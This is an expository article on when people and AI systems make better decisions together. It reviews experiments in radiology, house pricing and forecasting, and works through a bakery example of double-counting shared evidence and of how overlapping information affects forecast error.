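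The feedback operators get depends on the job as well as the interface. A baker knows by evening how many loaves she sold, while a child-welfare worker may wait months to see an outcome and never learn what would have happened otherwise. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) includes continuous training and evaluation among its design principles, along with defining goals and constraints and dividing up roles. The paper presents a framework drawn from several fields, so it proposes practices more than it tests them.

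### Experiments that vary what the person knows

The radiology study mentioned earlier, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to the question. It separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes it as covering 227 radiologists and 324 past chest X-rays. In the largest part of the study, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the history, and all three together.

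Seeing patients' histories improved the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored how much they overlapped with their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

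Following that advice means that every case sent to the AI alone is decided without the patient's history, even though the history was the information that helped. The radiologists in the study also had to combine the history with the AI's output in their heads. Nobody entered the history into the AI, or used software to weigh a radiologist's answer as Alur and colleagues propose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that private information has value and that experts combine it poorly with a machine's output, but it didn't test whether an interface that combines them would work better.

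Hemmer and colleagues used house prices to test the effect of information that only people have. They trained an AI on each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, but not its photograph. The 101 participants each priced 15 houses. For each house, they made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a final figure. About half of the participants could see the photographs. The table shows the average error.

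| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person and AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the team with photographs was significantly more accurate than the AI alone. Even with the photographs, people working on their own were much less accurate than the AI, and in the meta-analysis, teams with that imbalance usually did worse than the AI alone. This team did better because the photographs gave people information the AI lacked.

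Participants with photographs reduced the AI's error by $15,071, about a quarter of the $61,970 reduction possible if they had chosen the closer of their own estimate and the AI's for each house. Moving towards their own estimates when those were better reduced the error by $27,860, but their other changes increased it by a net $12,789. That increase was about as large without the photographs, so the extra information did not make people much better at leaving good estimates alone.

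Complementarity can come from private information, but also from people and AIs finding different cases hard. In a second experiment, 144 people classified distorted images with one of two AIs. Both AIs got 26.7% of the 15 images wrong, but one had been trained to do well on images that people find hard. People working with that AI got 14.6% wrong, compared with 24.7% for those working with the other AI and about 30% for people working alone. The researchers chose images on which the two AIs would be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

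### Counting the same evidence twice

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much the value of a second opinion depends on whether it rests on separate evidence. In the example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A single flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI work from separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%.

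Now suppose the doctor and the AI always react to the same mark on a scan. The AI's flag then adds nothing to the doctor's, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%, and may treat patients more than nine in ten of whom are healthy. This is an extreme case of correlation neglect, and it can happen without either of them making an unusual mistake in reading the scan.

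Usually the overlap is only partial. In the model that Amin and colleagues use, the person and the machine each hold a set of clues, and *λ* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If she knows how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap, her expected squared error is

1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

The three values of *τ* are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the starting estimate, the person's clues and the machine's clues. The first term is the error she would have without overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

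Suppose that a large bakery's daily demand typically differs from its usual level by 100 loaves. The manager and the forecasting software each have four clues about demand, and each clue is typically off by 200 loaves. Suppose also that they have the same four clues, which average 100 loaves above the usual level. The right forecast is then 50 loaves above the usual level, because the four clues together deserve as much weight as the usual level. A manager who treats the software's clues as new evidence counts each clue twice, as if there were eight, and forecasts 67 loaves above the usual level.

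The next table applies the formula to different amounts of overlap. The last column shows the error if someone pooled all the clues and counted each one once.

| Clues in common | Typical error of either alone | Error if the manager ignores the overlap | Error if each clue counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 71 loaves | 58 | 58 |
| 2 of 4 | 71 | 67 | 63 |
| 3 of 4 | 71 | 71 | 67 |
| 4 of 4 | 71 | 75 | 71 |

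If the manager and the software share two clues, she still gains from its advice despite counting those clues twice. If they share three, the double counting cancels the benefit of the one new clue. Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps someone who double counts if she already has less than half of the machine's clues. If she has more than half, a weak machine makes her decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them.

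The manager and the software can match the last column only if they share their separate clues. If they exchange only their overall readings, even a perfect calculation leaves an error of 65 loaves when they have two clues in common, because the readings do not show how much each clue contributed. An interface that collects the operator's observations can do slightly better than one that collects her conclusions. It also spares her from estimating the overlap, which the radiologists got wrong. The list of inputs and the instruction that cut forecasting error by 25% and 34% in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments probably worked in a similar way.

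### Errors in the same places

Choosing between human and machine answers does not help when both are wrong about the same cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects to more than 420 members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between the two, based on how confident each was, was right 69.3% of the time.

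People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using people's answers on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions those were, and on the three sets about deception it was no better than chance.

On questions where the model had little confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model answered correctly, and the 5.3-point improvement on those it got wrong was not significant. People were mainly copying correct answers that the model could have provided without them.

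The study was far too small to reliably detect an overall gain of 0.4 points. Its participants had no private information about the cases, so it mostly tested whether people have skills that the model lacks. They were lay raters on Prolific, who may be the least likely people to have those skills.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who reasons perfectly but does not know how accurate the AI is. If she knew, any new information in its estimate would help her. Otherwise, she is sure to benefit if the AI's estimates track the truth to some extent and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, she is sure to benefit only if the AI is accurate enough, and her own estimate noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

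In practice, people and models often err in the same direction. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors of people and of OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.963. The correlation was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similar the forecasting methods are, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, Byun and Wilder found it hard to make the models err differently from people. They tried several prompts, including one that asked for contrarian reasoning, but only one combination of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation. That combination reduced the squared error of the combined estimate by about 4%.

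Private information seems a more promising way than a prompt to make an operator's errors differ from the software's. A manager who knows about roadworks will be wrong on different days from software without that information, at least if she enters only what she knows about the roadworks.

Hospital data suggest that radiologists and AI can disagree on only a small share of scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,065 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, from before and after the introduction of an AI. Where AI predictions were available, the AI reported a clot that the radiologist did not in 1.74% of scans. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the introduction and 10.25% afterwards. These rates do not show who was right, and a small number of missed clots could matter a great deal. But most of any benefit has to come from a few cases,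 so an average over all scans could easily hide it.

### As machines become more capable

An operator's advantage in skill can shrink as the machine improves, even if the machine's data stay the same, but an advantage in information lasts until the machine gets that information.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a machine improves by extracting more clues from the data it can already reach. If it picks up these clues more or less at random, the share that the person also knows stays roughly constant. Eventually the machine does better alone than with a person who ignores the overlap. Suppose the bakery's software improves from four clues to six, and the manager already has three of them. The software's typical error alone is 63 loaves. When the manager combines its estimate with her own, the error is 64 if she ignores the overlap and 60 if she counts each clue once.

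The manager's fourth clue is still useful, but letting her make the final forecast has become a bad way to get it. In the model, the machine alone never does better than a person who combines its forecast perfectly with their own information. Automation becomes the better choice because people misuse what they are told, and a better interface could delay that switch.

The experimental evidence is mixed. The meta-analysis found losses when the AI was stronger, and Xu and colleagues found only a tiny gain, which suggests that people add less as machines overtake them. But the average effect in the meta-analysis rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, and teams did better with deep-learning models than with simpler ones. These results don't prove that stronger machines make better partners, because the tasks also changed over those years and the 2023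 effect could be zero. None of these studies followed the same team while its machine improved.

Tests by Pu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that skill does not replace missing information. A software agent that could complete every task with full instructions failed more than half of them when some details were missing. A later model may be better at guessing the details or noticing that they are missing, but it cannot deduce which of two equally sensible reports the user wants.

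Other advantages can disappear as soon as an engineer connects the machine to a new data source, even if its reasoning does not improve. The photographs in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues were private information only because the researchers withheld them from the model, and many current models can interpret photographs. The social workers in the child-welfare field experiment had an advantage partly because the text of referrals never reached the state's servers. Amin and colleagues accept that their constant overlap would not hold if the machine gained a new data source.

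The operator also has to change her behaviour when the software gains information she used to supply. In the earlier example, the bakery's software predicted sales of 400 loaves and the manager entered −60 for the roadworks. If the software starts reading the council's roadworks notices, it may forecast 340. A manager who hasn't heard about the new data will enter −60 again, and the bakery will bake 280 loaves when it could sell 340. The list of inputs on her screen therefore has to be updated on the same day as the software.
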